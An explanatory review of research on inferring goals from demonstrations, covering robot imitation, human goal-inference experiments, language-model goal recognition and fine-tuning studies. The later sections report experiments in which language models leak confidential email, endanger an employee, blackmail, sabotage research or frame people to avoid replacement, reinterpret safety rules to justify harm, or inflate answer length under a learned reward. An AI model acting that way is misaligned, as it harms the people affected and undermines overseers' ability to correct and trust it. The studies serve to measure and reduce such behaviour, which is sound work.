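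People also judged whether each inferred program matched the true intent. The method got three of the four tasks right, with either one or three demonstrations, and the comparison methods got none. Extra demonstrations refined the details of the programs, which explains why success rose while this score did not. Removing only the planner's scoring cut success after three demonstrations from 57% to 10%. That is a 47-point drop, so the 28-point gain is presumably over a stronger baseline. There were only four tasks, so adding a few more could change all these percentages considerably.

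### When the robot has different objects

A robot may have to pursue the same purpose with other objects. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, built a test with four levels of mismatch between a human's video and the robot's surroundings. In their example, the person in the video makes tea by steeping a tea bag:

| Level | What the robot has | What it can still reproduce |
|---|---|---|
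| 0 | The same tea bag in the same place | The movement |
| 1 | The same tea bag in a different place | The same end result |
| 2 | Loose tea leaves | The task of making tea |
| 3 | Matcha powder, which needs mixing | The purpose, a drink |

The researchers collected more than 20,000 pairs of recordings, each with a human video and a robot doing the corresponding task. They trained nine models, in 15 versions, on these pairs. Some models received the human video directly, while others received a detailed caption of it. The researchers tested them on five tasks from the training data and five new ones. They ran all 15 versions in simulation and four representative models on a real two-armed robot, where volunteers judged the results without knowing the model or the level.

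The models did badly on new tasks without further training. In simulation, the best version succeeded 13% of the time and most were below 10%. Zhou and colleagues present this in their summary as a limit for every model, but it applies only to simulation. On the real robot, XSkill, which learns skills common to human and robot videos, reached 33% after training on the largest set of tasks. $\pi_{0.5}$, which read captions, stayed at about 4%. Its captions stated the purpose of the task and the sequence of movements, so failing to infer the purpose cannot have been its only difficulty. It also had to turn the description into movements, and in these trials the robot's arms often jittered or its gripper closed too early.

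With ten demonstrations of each new task, XSkill rose from 10% to 73% in simulation, and ACT, with its best video encoder, rose from 2% to 84%. Some of this gain came from the ten demonstrations alone, since an ACT model trained only on them scored 76%. Earlier training on the paired recordings improved the final result for 12 of the 15 versions, and the benefit generally grew with the number of tasks it covered. On the real robot, XSkill scored 28% with the ten demonstrations alone and 49% with the earlier training as well.

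After this extra training, the four models on the real robot averaged 42% at levels 0 and 1, 39% at level 2 and 29% at level 3. Zhou and colleagues call the drop at level 3 a collapse and identify substituting an object with a different function as the main barrier to imitating intent. About two thirds of that drop came from XSkill, which fell from 56% at level 2 to 29% at level 3. ACT scored 33% at both levels. On the five familiar tasks, the average also fell at level 3, from 54% to 39%.

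The simulation results did not follow this pattern. On familiar tasks, the models did as well at level 3 as at level 0, and they did worst at level 2. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how they built the simulation. Level 2 also switched which arm did the work, and at level 3 the robot could often handle the substitute much like the original object.

Even on the real robot, it is unclear how much of the drop in performance at level 3 comes from misunderstanding the purpose. Each task had only one substitute per level, and every level had the same amount of training data, so the training data apparently already showed a robot using the substitute. Many of the failures were mechanical, such as a gripper closing before it reached the object. A substitute may be harder to hold as well as harder to recognise as useful.

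### Why a few demonstrations go so far

Our walker's three steps left some doubt about the goal, partly because the model had no action for stopping. A robot demonstration normally ends when the person has finished the task, so the last frame shows the green ball in the basket, which alone rules out most other goals.

The objects on the table can also reveal the task. Zhou and colleagues tested this in simulation by showing models a video of an unrelated task. ACT still completed the original task on 30% of trials, compared with 81% when shown the right video. It must have inferred the task partly from the scene, since a mug next to a rack suggests only a few possible tasks. Diffusion Policy dropped from 67% to zero, so not all the models could do this.

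Varying the scene between demonstrations quickly rules out wrong explanations. Suppose a person puts a red block in a bowl, and four wrong rules also fit, such as "use the nearest block" or "use the largest block". If each wrong rule has a one in three chance of fitting another randomly arranged scene, on average fewer than one of the four will still fit after two more demonstrations. This works because the experimenters rearrange the objects. If the red block were the nearest every time, even a hundred demonstrations would not distinguish "use the red block" from "use the nearest block".

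Much of the necessary knowledge also comes from outside the demonstrations. Zandonati and colleagues' planner could already pick up, move and place objects, and their vision-language model had general knowledge of how people sort and tidy. The demonstrations only had to show which combination of these operations the person wanted. In Cowling's experiment, $\pi_{0.5}$ had already been trained to control other robots. For ACT too, the number of demonstrations is a rough measure of the data. A dozen of Cowling's recordings contain about 6,000 frames, each paired with an action, although they show only 12 attempts by one person.

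The tests also stay close to the training data. Cowling's ten arrangements lay within the area that the demonstrations covered, with the same balls on the same table. A policy could succeed by interpolating between recordings, without learning that the ball belongs in the basket. Simulation can further inflate results from small samples. With ten demonstrations of each new task and no other training, ACT scored 76% in Zhou and colleagues' simulation but only 22% on their real robot. Planning software produced the simulated demonstrations from fixed waypoints, so they were probably more consistent than a person's.

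### Decisions the recordings leave out

These experiments mostly measure the end result. In Cowling's test, a trial was a success if the ball was in the basket in time, however close the arm came to hitting the camera. The researchers also chose tasks with a single clear goal, so the demonstrator rarely had to trade off one aim against another.

Zandonati and colleagues' programs can express a limit, such as keeping a mug upright throughout, but they cannot directly express a trade-off, such as keeping away from a laptop unless the detour is very long. The planner weighs costs when it chooses movements, but the researchers set those costs rather than having the method infer them from the person. If our driver weighs the cyclist's room against a passenger's need to reach a hospital, the programs would have to describe that trade-off as a fixed condition or leave it out.

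The experts made some of the harder surgical decisions before the recordings of SRT-H's task began. Surgeons try not to clip or cut anything until they can clearly see both the duct and the artery, and Hansen and colleagues had already prepared each gallbladder to this standard. They also excluded about 10% of the tissues because the artery branched or crossed the duct. A surgeon who finds this in a patient may dissect further, ask a colleague or change the plan. The training data contain no examples of these choices, and none of the task's 17 steps is to stop and get help.

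## Experiments on how people read and show intentions

People can guess each other's goals from very little evidence. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, seeing a single action can change an observer's view of what someone wants. Researchers use these guesses as a benchmark for machines and as a clue to how machines could infer goals without an enormous amount of computation.

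### Figures in a maze

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether the noisily rational model describes how people guess others' goals. Sixteen people watched a small circle move through a maze with three marked goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. Each of the 99 clips paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the circle was pursuing at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw one or more complete paths and predicted the circle's route from a new starting point.

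Baker and colleagues compared people's average ratings with three Bayesian models and a rule of thumb, which assumes that the figure is heading for whatever it last moved towards. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

| Model | Guessing as the figure moves | Looking back | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
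| Goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Rule of thumb | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did well in the first experiment because most clips were easy. It did badly when the figure had walked round a wall with a gap in it. The figure's latest moves then fitted goals A and B equally well, but people rated A nearly twice as likely because a figure heading for B would have gone through the gap.

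No model was best in every experiment. When a figure passed through the same out-of-the-way spot from several starting points, people inferred that it meant to stop there, whereas the model with changing goals treated each detour as a change of goal. People seem to have several ideas of what a goal can be, and these experiments don't show how they choose among them.

### Plans that fail

*A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* describes experiments in which 18-month-old infants watched an adult try and fail to do something, then did what the adult had been trying to do. The noisily rational model handles such cases poorly because it treats every mistake as a slip in a single action, while many failures come from not planning far enough ahead.

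*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who makes a short plan, carries it out and then plans again. The program keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It extends the plans as it observes new actions and drops the guesses that no longer fit, so it never has to work out a complete plan for every goal.

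The researchers tested the program in mazes where a figure wants one of three gems and each key opens only one door. In one clip, the figure uses its first key on a door near the blue gem instead of first collecting two other keys, so it can no longer reach the gem. The program still infers that the figure wanted the blue gem.

In a pilot study, eight people judged ten clips, six of which showed inefficient or failed plans. The program's guesses correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In one clip, the figure turned back for a second key, and people switched their guess from the yellow gem to the blue one. The IRL method still rated yellow as more likely, because its model of random slips makes it quite likely that the figure would undo its own steps.

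The researchers also checked the guesses against the figure's true goal. Three quarters of the way through, the program ranked the right gem first 74% of the time, and 79% of the time when real people had controlled the figure. A version of the IRL method reached 80%, but only when it was given the complete paths in advance. Otherwise it did no better than chance.

### Guessing without a list

Those mazes had only three gems to choose from. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024), 100 people watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed which English word the person was spelling. Depending on the blocks, between 145 and 807 words were possible.

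The researchers' program completes the visible word fragments, much as a phone suggests the rest of a word, and then checks each suggestion against the person's actions. If someone puts I on top of N and K, "pink" is a natural guess. If they then put T on top of P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because they would have to move the T again to reach the P.

This program's guesses overlapped with people's by 0.33 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. A full Bayesian calculation over every possible word scored 0.31, and completing fragments without the check scored 0.30 to 0.32. The differences are small, but the version that matched people most closely kept only two guesses at a time. People may therefore cope with so many possible goals by considering only a few well-chosen candidates.

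### Hands and blocks

Unlike a dot in a maze, a person moving real blocks uses their hands and can drop things. In November 2026, Shah, Saeed and colleagues published experiments on how people interpret someone rearranging blocks, in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*. The main experiment had 60 participants, after the researchers excluded 23 others for inconsistent answers.

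Each participant completed 36 trials of two kinds. In goal trials, they saw five coloured blocks, with one or two hands grasping one or two of them, and judged which of two final arrangements the person was aiming for. In action trials, they saw the starting and final arrangements and judged which of two first moves the person had made. Many trials repeated an arrangement in different colours, so there were only 17 distinct situations.

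The researchers' model, GenEA, plans at three levels. It chooses a sequence of actions, such as picking up a block or putting it in its final place, works out the arm movements, and simulates how gravity then affects the blocks. A plan's probability falls exponentially as the energy of its movements increases. To compare two goals or two first moves, GenEA compares the most probable plan for each.

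Its preferences had a correlation of 0.88 with people's average ratings. Shah and colleagues found significantly weaker correlations for all the rival models:

- the same planner without the physics simulation
- simple rules, which favoured the final arrangement that needed the least further movement, or the first move that left the fewest blocks to shift
- ChatGPT v5, which received the images, a description of the task and some practice questions

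The physics mattered most when a block could fall into place by itself. In one action trial, a black block leaned on a yellow one, and removing the yellow block would let the black one drop upright. People only slightly preferred a one-handed first move to a two-handed one. When the black block leaned too far to right itself, they strongly preferred two hands. GenEA showed the same shift.

People also answered faster when GenEA favoured one option more clearly (a correlation of −0.54), which suggests that GenEA partly captures how they reach a judgement. In a second experiment, 60 participants judged whether someone had used one hand or two, and GenEA's correlation with their ratings was 0.93.

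The comparison with ChatGPT is less informative than it looks because GenEA received the exact position of every block, while ChatGPT worked from pictures. Some of ChatGPT's errors may therefore have come from misreading the scene. Participants also always chose between two options the researchers supplied, which is much easier than guessing what someone is building.

### Agreeing with people and being right

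A high correlation with human judgements shows that a system guesses as people do, but people can be wrong. Some of the 2024 word puzzles were deliberately misleading, with early moves that suggested one word but prepared for another. In one puzzle, both the participants and the program kept favouring "atom" and "custom" because of misleading moves. A program that makes the same mistakes as people is a better model of how they guess, but it is less accurate at identifying the goal.

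Suppose a hundred onlookers watch our office worker leave by door A, and none of them knows that door B is locked. They may all wrongly conclude that the worker prefers A, and a system that agrees with them perfectly would make the same mistake.

In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) score systems only on how closely their answers match people's, because they think probability judgements about another person's mind have no correct answer to check against. Their system uses a language model to turn written rules and pictures into a formal description, and a Bayesian planner to infer the goal from it. In mazes where one key opened several doors, its correlation with people's ratings was 0.75, compared with 0.52 for OpenAI's o3 model. The ratings from two halves of the participants had a correlation of 0.80, so the system agreed with people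 nearly as well as they agreed with each other, though these correlations don't measure accuracy.

### Language models as goal recognisers

Tests from automated planning research have right answers because a program with a known goal produced the actions. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (May 2026), Gusmão, Oren and colleagues gave such tests to four language models without any examples or extra training. The tasks involved stacking blocks, truck deliveries, dock-worker robots, and a simple campus problem with two possible goals. Each prompt contained the rules, the starting situation, a list of possible goals (about 14 on average) and some of the actions in order.

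The comparison method works out in advance which actions every plan for a goal must include, known as landmarks, and counts how many have appeared. The table shows how often the true goal was among those ranked joint first:

| Share of actions shown | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 3% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% | 7% |
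| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% | 21% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% | 25% |

When shown 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS had the highest score, partly because it ranked nearly five goals joint first on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. When Gusmão and colleagues divided the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals ranked first, the landmark method led by 39% to 28%. When shown all the actions, GPT-OSS usually ranked a single goal first and was slightly ahead on this measure.

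GPT-4o did no better when given all the actions than when given a tenth of them. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general knowledge of which goals are plausible and failed to use the evidence. Another possible reason is that it did less reasoning. It produced about 900 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, while GPT-OSS produced between 7,000 and 11,000.

The models' explanations often contradicted their scores. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that none of the goals mentioned a certain block, when several did. It also tended to favour whichever goal came first in the list. GPT-5.4 reasoned better about missing steps but often settled on one goal too early. GPT-OSS sometimes mistook a halfway stage for the finished result. Qwen often returned nothing, or called the actions impossible because steps were missing. The prompt contained no warning that steps could be missing,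 so some of these errors might disappear with clearer instructions. All four models are well behind the best available at the end of 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

### Showing versus doing

In all these experiments, the person or figure acts as if nobody were watching. A teacher chooses actions partly for what a learner will conclude from them. Mark Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled this as

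$$P_{\text{show}}(\tau \mid R) \propto P_{\text{learn}}(R \mid \tau)^{\alpha},$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory, $P_{\text{learn}}(R \mid \tau)$ is the probability a learner would give the true goal $R$ after seeing it, and $\alpha$ is how strongly the teacher favours informative trajectories.

They asked people to move through grids in which some coloured tiles could be dangerous. Some participants simply did the task, while others showed someone else which tiles were safe. The two groups differed in the way the model predicted, and the teachers chose more informative paths. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which does not account for teaching, also learned more from the teachers' demonstrations. This may be why Trinh and colleagues' system needed fewer demonstrations from people than from simulated teachers.

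For example, suppose our walker goes to a café on 70% of mornings and a bakery on the rest. The main street leads to either in 10 minutes. A side street leads to the café in 11 minutes and to the bakery in 16. If each minute lowers the reward by 1 and $\beta = 1$, a walker who just wants coffee takes the main street 73% of the time, and one who just wants bread nearly always does. An observer who sees the walker turn into the main street should give the café a probability of 0.63. If the walker turns into the side street instead, that probability should be over 0.99. A walker who wants to show that the café is the goal can therefore almost rule out the bakery by walking for one extra minute.

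### Wrongly assuming a lesson

A learner that expects a lesson can also draw conclusions from what the teacher doesn't do. If the walker always takes the side street to show that the goal is the café, then taking the main street must mean the bakery. But if the walker is only going for coffee, this conclusion is wrong 73% of the time. The table shows how often each kind of learner guesses the destination correctly:

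| | Walker just walking | Walker teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Learner that takes actions at face value | 70% | 70% |
| Learner that assumes teaching | 49% | 100% |

The face-value learner always guesses the café, since it remains the likelier destination on either street.

Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that a similar ordering holds in any task where the person and the robot share a payoff. By definition, the face-value learner responds as well as possible to someone merely acting, so a learner that expects teaching can't do better with that person. The teacher responds as well as possible to the face-value learner, so that learner does at least as well with a teacher as with someone merely acting. A robot that doesn't know which kind of person it is watching therefore has a better guarantee if it takes the actions at face value, though it gives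 up some of the benefit when the person is teaching.

Their tests with human demonstrations supported the theory but also showed that the teaching assumption is fragile, because people who mean to teach may not teach in the way the learner expects. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* notes that a teacher and a learner can usually allow for each other's reasoning in many consistent ways. They can therefore misunderstand each other even when both know that a lesson is going on.

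The assumption also affects what a system learns from actions that a recording doesn't show. An instructor who wanted a learner to know that the grass verge can be used in an emergency would probably demonstrate it, so its absence from a thorough lesson is some evidence against using it. Our driver's half-minute recording came from an ordinary journey, so a system that treated it as a lesson could wrongly conclude that the verge is forbidden.

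## Training experiments on what language models learn from example behaviour

A demonstration for a language model is a prompt, such as a question, paired with the answer an expert would give. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to reproduce such answers, so it is behaviour cloning applied to text. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the whole answer.

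Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_j$ is the $j$th token of the expert's answer, $y_{<j}$ is the part of the answer before it, and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. Suppose an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. The whole answer has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of 1.02. If training raises the first probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.43. The loss depends only on how probable the expert's exact words are, so a harmless paraphrase and a dangerous mistake can have the same effect on it.

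The method became standard after OpenAI's InstructGPT models of 2022. OpenAI paid labellers to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. Labellers then ranked several of the model's answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to produce a reward for further training. Zeng and colleagues note that example answers usually cost more to collect than rankings, and that models trained on both generally do better than models trained on examples alone. The "expert" can now also be a stronger language model, as in most of the experiments below.

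Text is simpler than driving in that choosing a token always adds that token to the answer, so the learner needs no model of its surroundings to predict the effect. Distribution shift still occurs, because in use the model continues from its own words rather than the expert's. The 2024 proof that cloning need not get worse on long tasks assumes that training finds the smallest possible loss. Zeng and colleagues point out that training can't guarantee this for neural networks, and they know of no study of how much it matters when training falls short of that minimum.

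### Two values from the same cheese

Example answers, like a driver's log, can fit several goals. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether explanations read beforehand determine which goal a model learns. The work came from a research fellowship at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. A Model Spec is a document that describes how a model should behave, and midtraining is a stage of training between learning to predict ordinary text and learning from example answers. The experiment had four steps:

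1. Write two Model Specs that contain the same preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One explains them by a liking for affordable things, the other by a liking for American things.
2. Take two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that has not yet learned to chat, and train each on a varied collection of artificial documents discussing one of the specs.
3. Fine-tune both copies on the same statements about cheese.
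4. Ask both about subjects that have nothing to do with cheese.

The first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese statements showed the values less strongly.

One way to understand this is as Bayesian reasoning, although nothing in the training explicitly calculates probabilities of goals. Suppose that, after the first set of documents, the probability is 0.20 that the model values affordability, 0.02 that it has a pro-American preference, and 0.78 that it has neither value. Suppose also that a model with either value is ten times as likely to make the cheese statements as a model with neither. After the statements, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.07 and 0.26. Affordability is still ten times as likely as pro-American preference, because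 the statements fit both equally well. But the model is now much more likely to have one of the two values, which would explain why documents and examples together did more than documents alone.

The effect is less dependable than the original experiment suggests. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six small models, as closely as the published materials allowed. Documents praising American things might on their own make a model more pro-American, so the researchers calculated how much the combination added beyond the separate effects of the documents and the cheese statements. Of twelve results (two values in each of six models), six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. In Llama, the combination had an effect for American preference but not for affordability. In three of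 the models, the American documents had a stronger effect without the cheese statements than with them. Each result came from a single training run, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

### Harmful choices at work

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a more serious problem, in which a model handles a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. The model can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. The example answers came from short conversations with no email system or tools, so the test was very different from the training.

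The documents discussed a spec about self-preservation. It explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a good end may not justify harmful means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The main comparison method used example answers that included written-out reasoning, without the documents. The table gives the share of harmful choices in two models made by the Chinese company Alibaba:

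| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Example answers with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example answers | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues got similar figures when they tested the models that Li and colleagues had released. They measured 3% and 11% for the combined method, and almost exactly the published figures for the comparison. In the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that the models in this test had been trained to chat before they were trained on the documents. The cheese experiment used the intended order, with the documents first.

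The advantage depends on how many example answers there are. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. The documents let Qwen2.5-32B reach a similar result with about a fortieth of the examples, though this doesn't count the resources needed to produce the documents. On Qwen3-32B, examples with reasoning caught up as their number grew, and both methods came so close to zero harmful choices that the test could no longer show whether one was still better.

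Training on documents without matching example answers has had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment from March 2026 with 340 million tokens of invented scenarios in which an AI behaves well or badly. The documents changed a model's answers to similar multiple-choice questions. But after training on mathematics and coding, models that had read about good conduct, bad conduct or neither behaved about equally well in realistic tasks using tools. Anthropic found more lasting effects from documents about the values it wants Claude to have, but its later training included examples of harmless conduct, which OpenAI had deliberately left out.

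### Examples with reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of example answers for correcting a fault in Claude Sonnet 4. This 2025 model sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in invented scenarios. Three tests measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Without extra training, the average rate across the three tests was 22%.

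They first had Claude generate thousands of scenarios much like the tests, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did nothing wrong. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct only to 15%, though this should have been the easiest case for behaviour cloning, since every example showed the right conduct in nearly the same situation.

The researchers then generated new answers to these scenarios with an extra instruction. The best version of the instruction told the model to think carefully about its role, be open about uncertainty, respect rules and leave final decisions to people. In the new answers, the model still did nothing wrong, but it more often explained the ethical stakes. The researchers removed the instruction before training, so the trained model saw only the answers. After training, misconduct fell to about 3%.

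In a third set of examples, a user, not the model, faced the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gave careful advice.

| Examples added | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, correct conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, correct conduct with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
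| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of near-copies, with about 1/28 as much text. It also produced the best result on a broader automated assessment of misconduct, which suggests that the model had learned more than how to pass three tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but still misbehaved more often than later Claude models in unfamiliar situations. This comparison is weaker evidence because the models differ in many other ways.

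### Reasons, quality or variety

Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the reasons in the examples. They ran ablations, experiments that leave out one part of a method at a time, to find out which steps in producing the advice mattered. In the full process, Claude first drafted a user's dilemma and improved the draft. It then wrote an answer under an instruction to follow its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have. Finally, it reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer.

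Skipping the step that improves the user's dilemma raised misconduct from about 1% to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite of the answer raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no extra examples. So rewriting the answers mattered far more than improving the dilemmas. But a rewrite can change the advice, the reasons for it, its detail and its tone all at once. None of the ablations isolates the effect of the reasons, which would require comparing two sets of answers with identical advice, one of them with the explanations removed.

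The near-copies come closer, since the model behaved correctly in both sets. The results were similar when Kutasov and colleagues cut every set to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. But the extra instruction encouraged openness and deference to people as well as reasoning, and any of these could have helped.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of reasons more fairly by writing three specs around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added explanations, and one added more detailed rules until it was as long as the version with explanations. Both additions reduced harmful choices, but the explanations worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this appeared in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. In Qwen3-32B,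 the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Reasons therefore seem to have some effect beyond that of the extra text, at least on how a model interprets its rules.

Variety has a separate and apparently smaller effect. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools to simple chat exercises. The model never needed the tools and the users' requests were unchanged, but reinforcement learning then reduced misconduct slightly faster.

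Examples with too little variety can teach a model a habit that no single example contains. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to teach a model to ask for clarification when a request is unclear. Each example was reasonable, but hardly any contained a request clear enough to answer directly, so the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when someone wanted to know what 1 + 1 is. Cowling's robots similarly learned to wait before moving because the operator had usually paused at the start.

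The evidence from these experiments is strongest for the quality of the finished answers. Good reasons are probably part of that quality, but the experiments don't establish how large a part.

### Rewards from example answers

All the methods so far train the model to reproduce text. Two others apply inverse reinforcement learning to text. They construct a reward from example answers, have the model write its own answers, and train it on the scores those answers receive.

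PARED, which Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, introduced, describes each answer by eight numbers. These are a score for helpfulness, a score for harmlessness, the answer's length, and its mix of topics. Another language model supplies the first two. The method then works as follows:

1. Collect the expert's answers and some of the model's own answers.
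2. Train a simple classifier to estimate, from the eight numbers, the probability $D$ that an answer came from the expert.
3. Use $\log D$ as the reward. An answer that looks certain to be the expert's scores 0, and one that could equally well be either scores −0.69.
4. Train the model to write answers with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.
5. Retrain the classifier on the model's latest answers and return to step 3.

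Despite the title, the expert was GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, which wrote separate answers for adults and for children. The learner was Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model. Another language model compared each trained version's answers with those of the original Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows how often it preferred the trained version, leaving out ties:

| Training | 4,000 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
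| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then learning to favour the expert's answers over its own | 82.0% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then a reward of helpfulness plus harmlessness | 73.8% | – |

With 500 examples, the inferred reward was more useful than copying. With 4,000, copying alone did better than PARED alone, and the two together did best. The reward in the last row uses the same helpfulness and harmlessness scores as PARED but doesn't learn from the expert how to weigh them, and it made the fine-tuned model worse. On Gemma 3-4B, a Google model, however, the simpler reward reached 75.9%, while fine-tuning followed by PARED reached 61.8%.

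Because the reward has named parts, Wiliński and colleagues could see one of its faults. The classifier they had fitted at the start rated longer answers higher. When they kept it fixed, the fine-tuned model's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, compared with 532 for the examples, and the model's score dropped to 58.1%. The classifier rated these answers as more expert-like than the expert's own. Retraining the classifier during fine-tuning kept the average near 648 tokens.

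The expert was not aiming for length. A reward that separates the expert from one version of the learner is only one of many that fit the examples, and it can lead a stronger learner to do things the expert would not. Removing length from the eight numbers also solved the problem, but the researchers could do this only because they already knew that length was not the goal.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, took the reward from fine-tuning itself. They fine-tuned a model on examples and compared it with the same model before fine-tuning:

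$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If fine-tuning made an answer four times as likely, its reward is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If fine-tuning made the answer less likely, its reward is negative. The model then answers new prompts, which don't need expert answers, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, makes high-reward answers more likely.

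A formula in Zeng and colleagues' tutorial helps explain what this does. Suppose training also subtracts a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving away from the base model. The best possible policy is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is the fine-tuned model. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an answer that fine-tuning made four times as likely becomes sixteen times as likely, before rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. The reward therefore pushes the model further in the direction that fine-tuning already moved it. If the examples contain a consistent mistake, the reward should push the model further towards that mistake too. Zhang and colleagues warn that the reward is less reliable on new prompts when the examples are poor.

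The extra stage raised the average score of Mistral-7B, a small model, on four tests from 30.0 after fine-tuning to 32.4. Continuing the fine-tuning instead lowered the score to 24.2, mainly because performance on mathematics problems collapsed. On Llama 3-8B, the extra stage raised accuracy in following precise instructions from 28% to 41%, but accuracy on graduate-level questions answered with step-by-step reasoning fell from 26% to 18%. These tests measure general ability and are weak evidence of whether a model has learned an expert's trade-offs or limits.

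### Knowing a principle and acting on it

Training experiments have an advantage over recordings of people at work, such as office staff, because researchers choose the examples. They can change one part of the training, keep the rest the same and attribute any difference in the model's behaviour to that part. It is much harder to establish which principle produced the behaviour, because several principles may lead to the same choices in every test.

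Baines and colleagues invented a world to separate two such principles. In it, AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, either by always choosing the cheapest crew or by following a charter. The charter sets minimum qualifications and then favours crews that have had less work, whatever they cost. The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of documents about one kind of clerk or the other. They then fine-tuned the copies on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same crew. When the principles later led to different crews, the model trained on documents about charter-following clerks followed the charter 90% of the time, and the other model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

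Baines and colleagues next replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured the opposite principle. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. They consider this a sign that the effect of the documents is fragile. It may also be partly sound inference, since the other 8,028 examples fit both principles equally well. Either way, it is a practical problem, because 2% of a large collection of real example answers could easily conflict with the intended principle.

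The contrary examples also changed how the model responded to price. Before, it followed the charter at about the same rate however much more the charter's choice cost, as an expert keeping to a limit would. Afterwards, it abandoned the charter more often as the extra cost rose, as if making a trade-off. Our driver's half-minute recording was not enough to distinguish a limit from a trade-off, but here the researchers could set the price and see how the choices changed.

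The charter model also had trouble with rules it had only read about. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, and only the documents covered the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed the two undemonstrated clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read the documents. For Gemma 3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The improvement was smaller still when the documents described these clauses without showing anyone applying them. Most of these results come from one training run each, and AI companies may have better methods than the public ones Baines and colleagues used.

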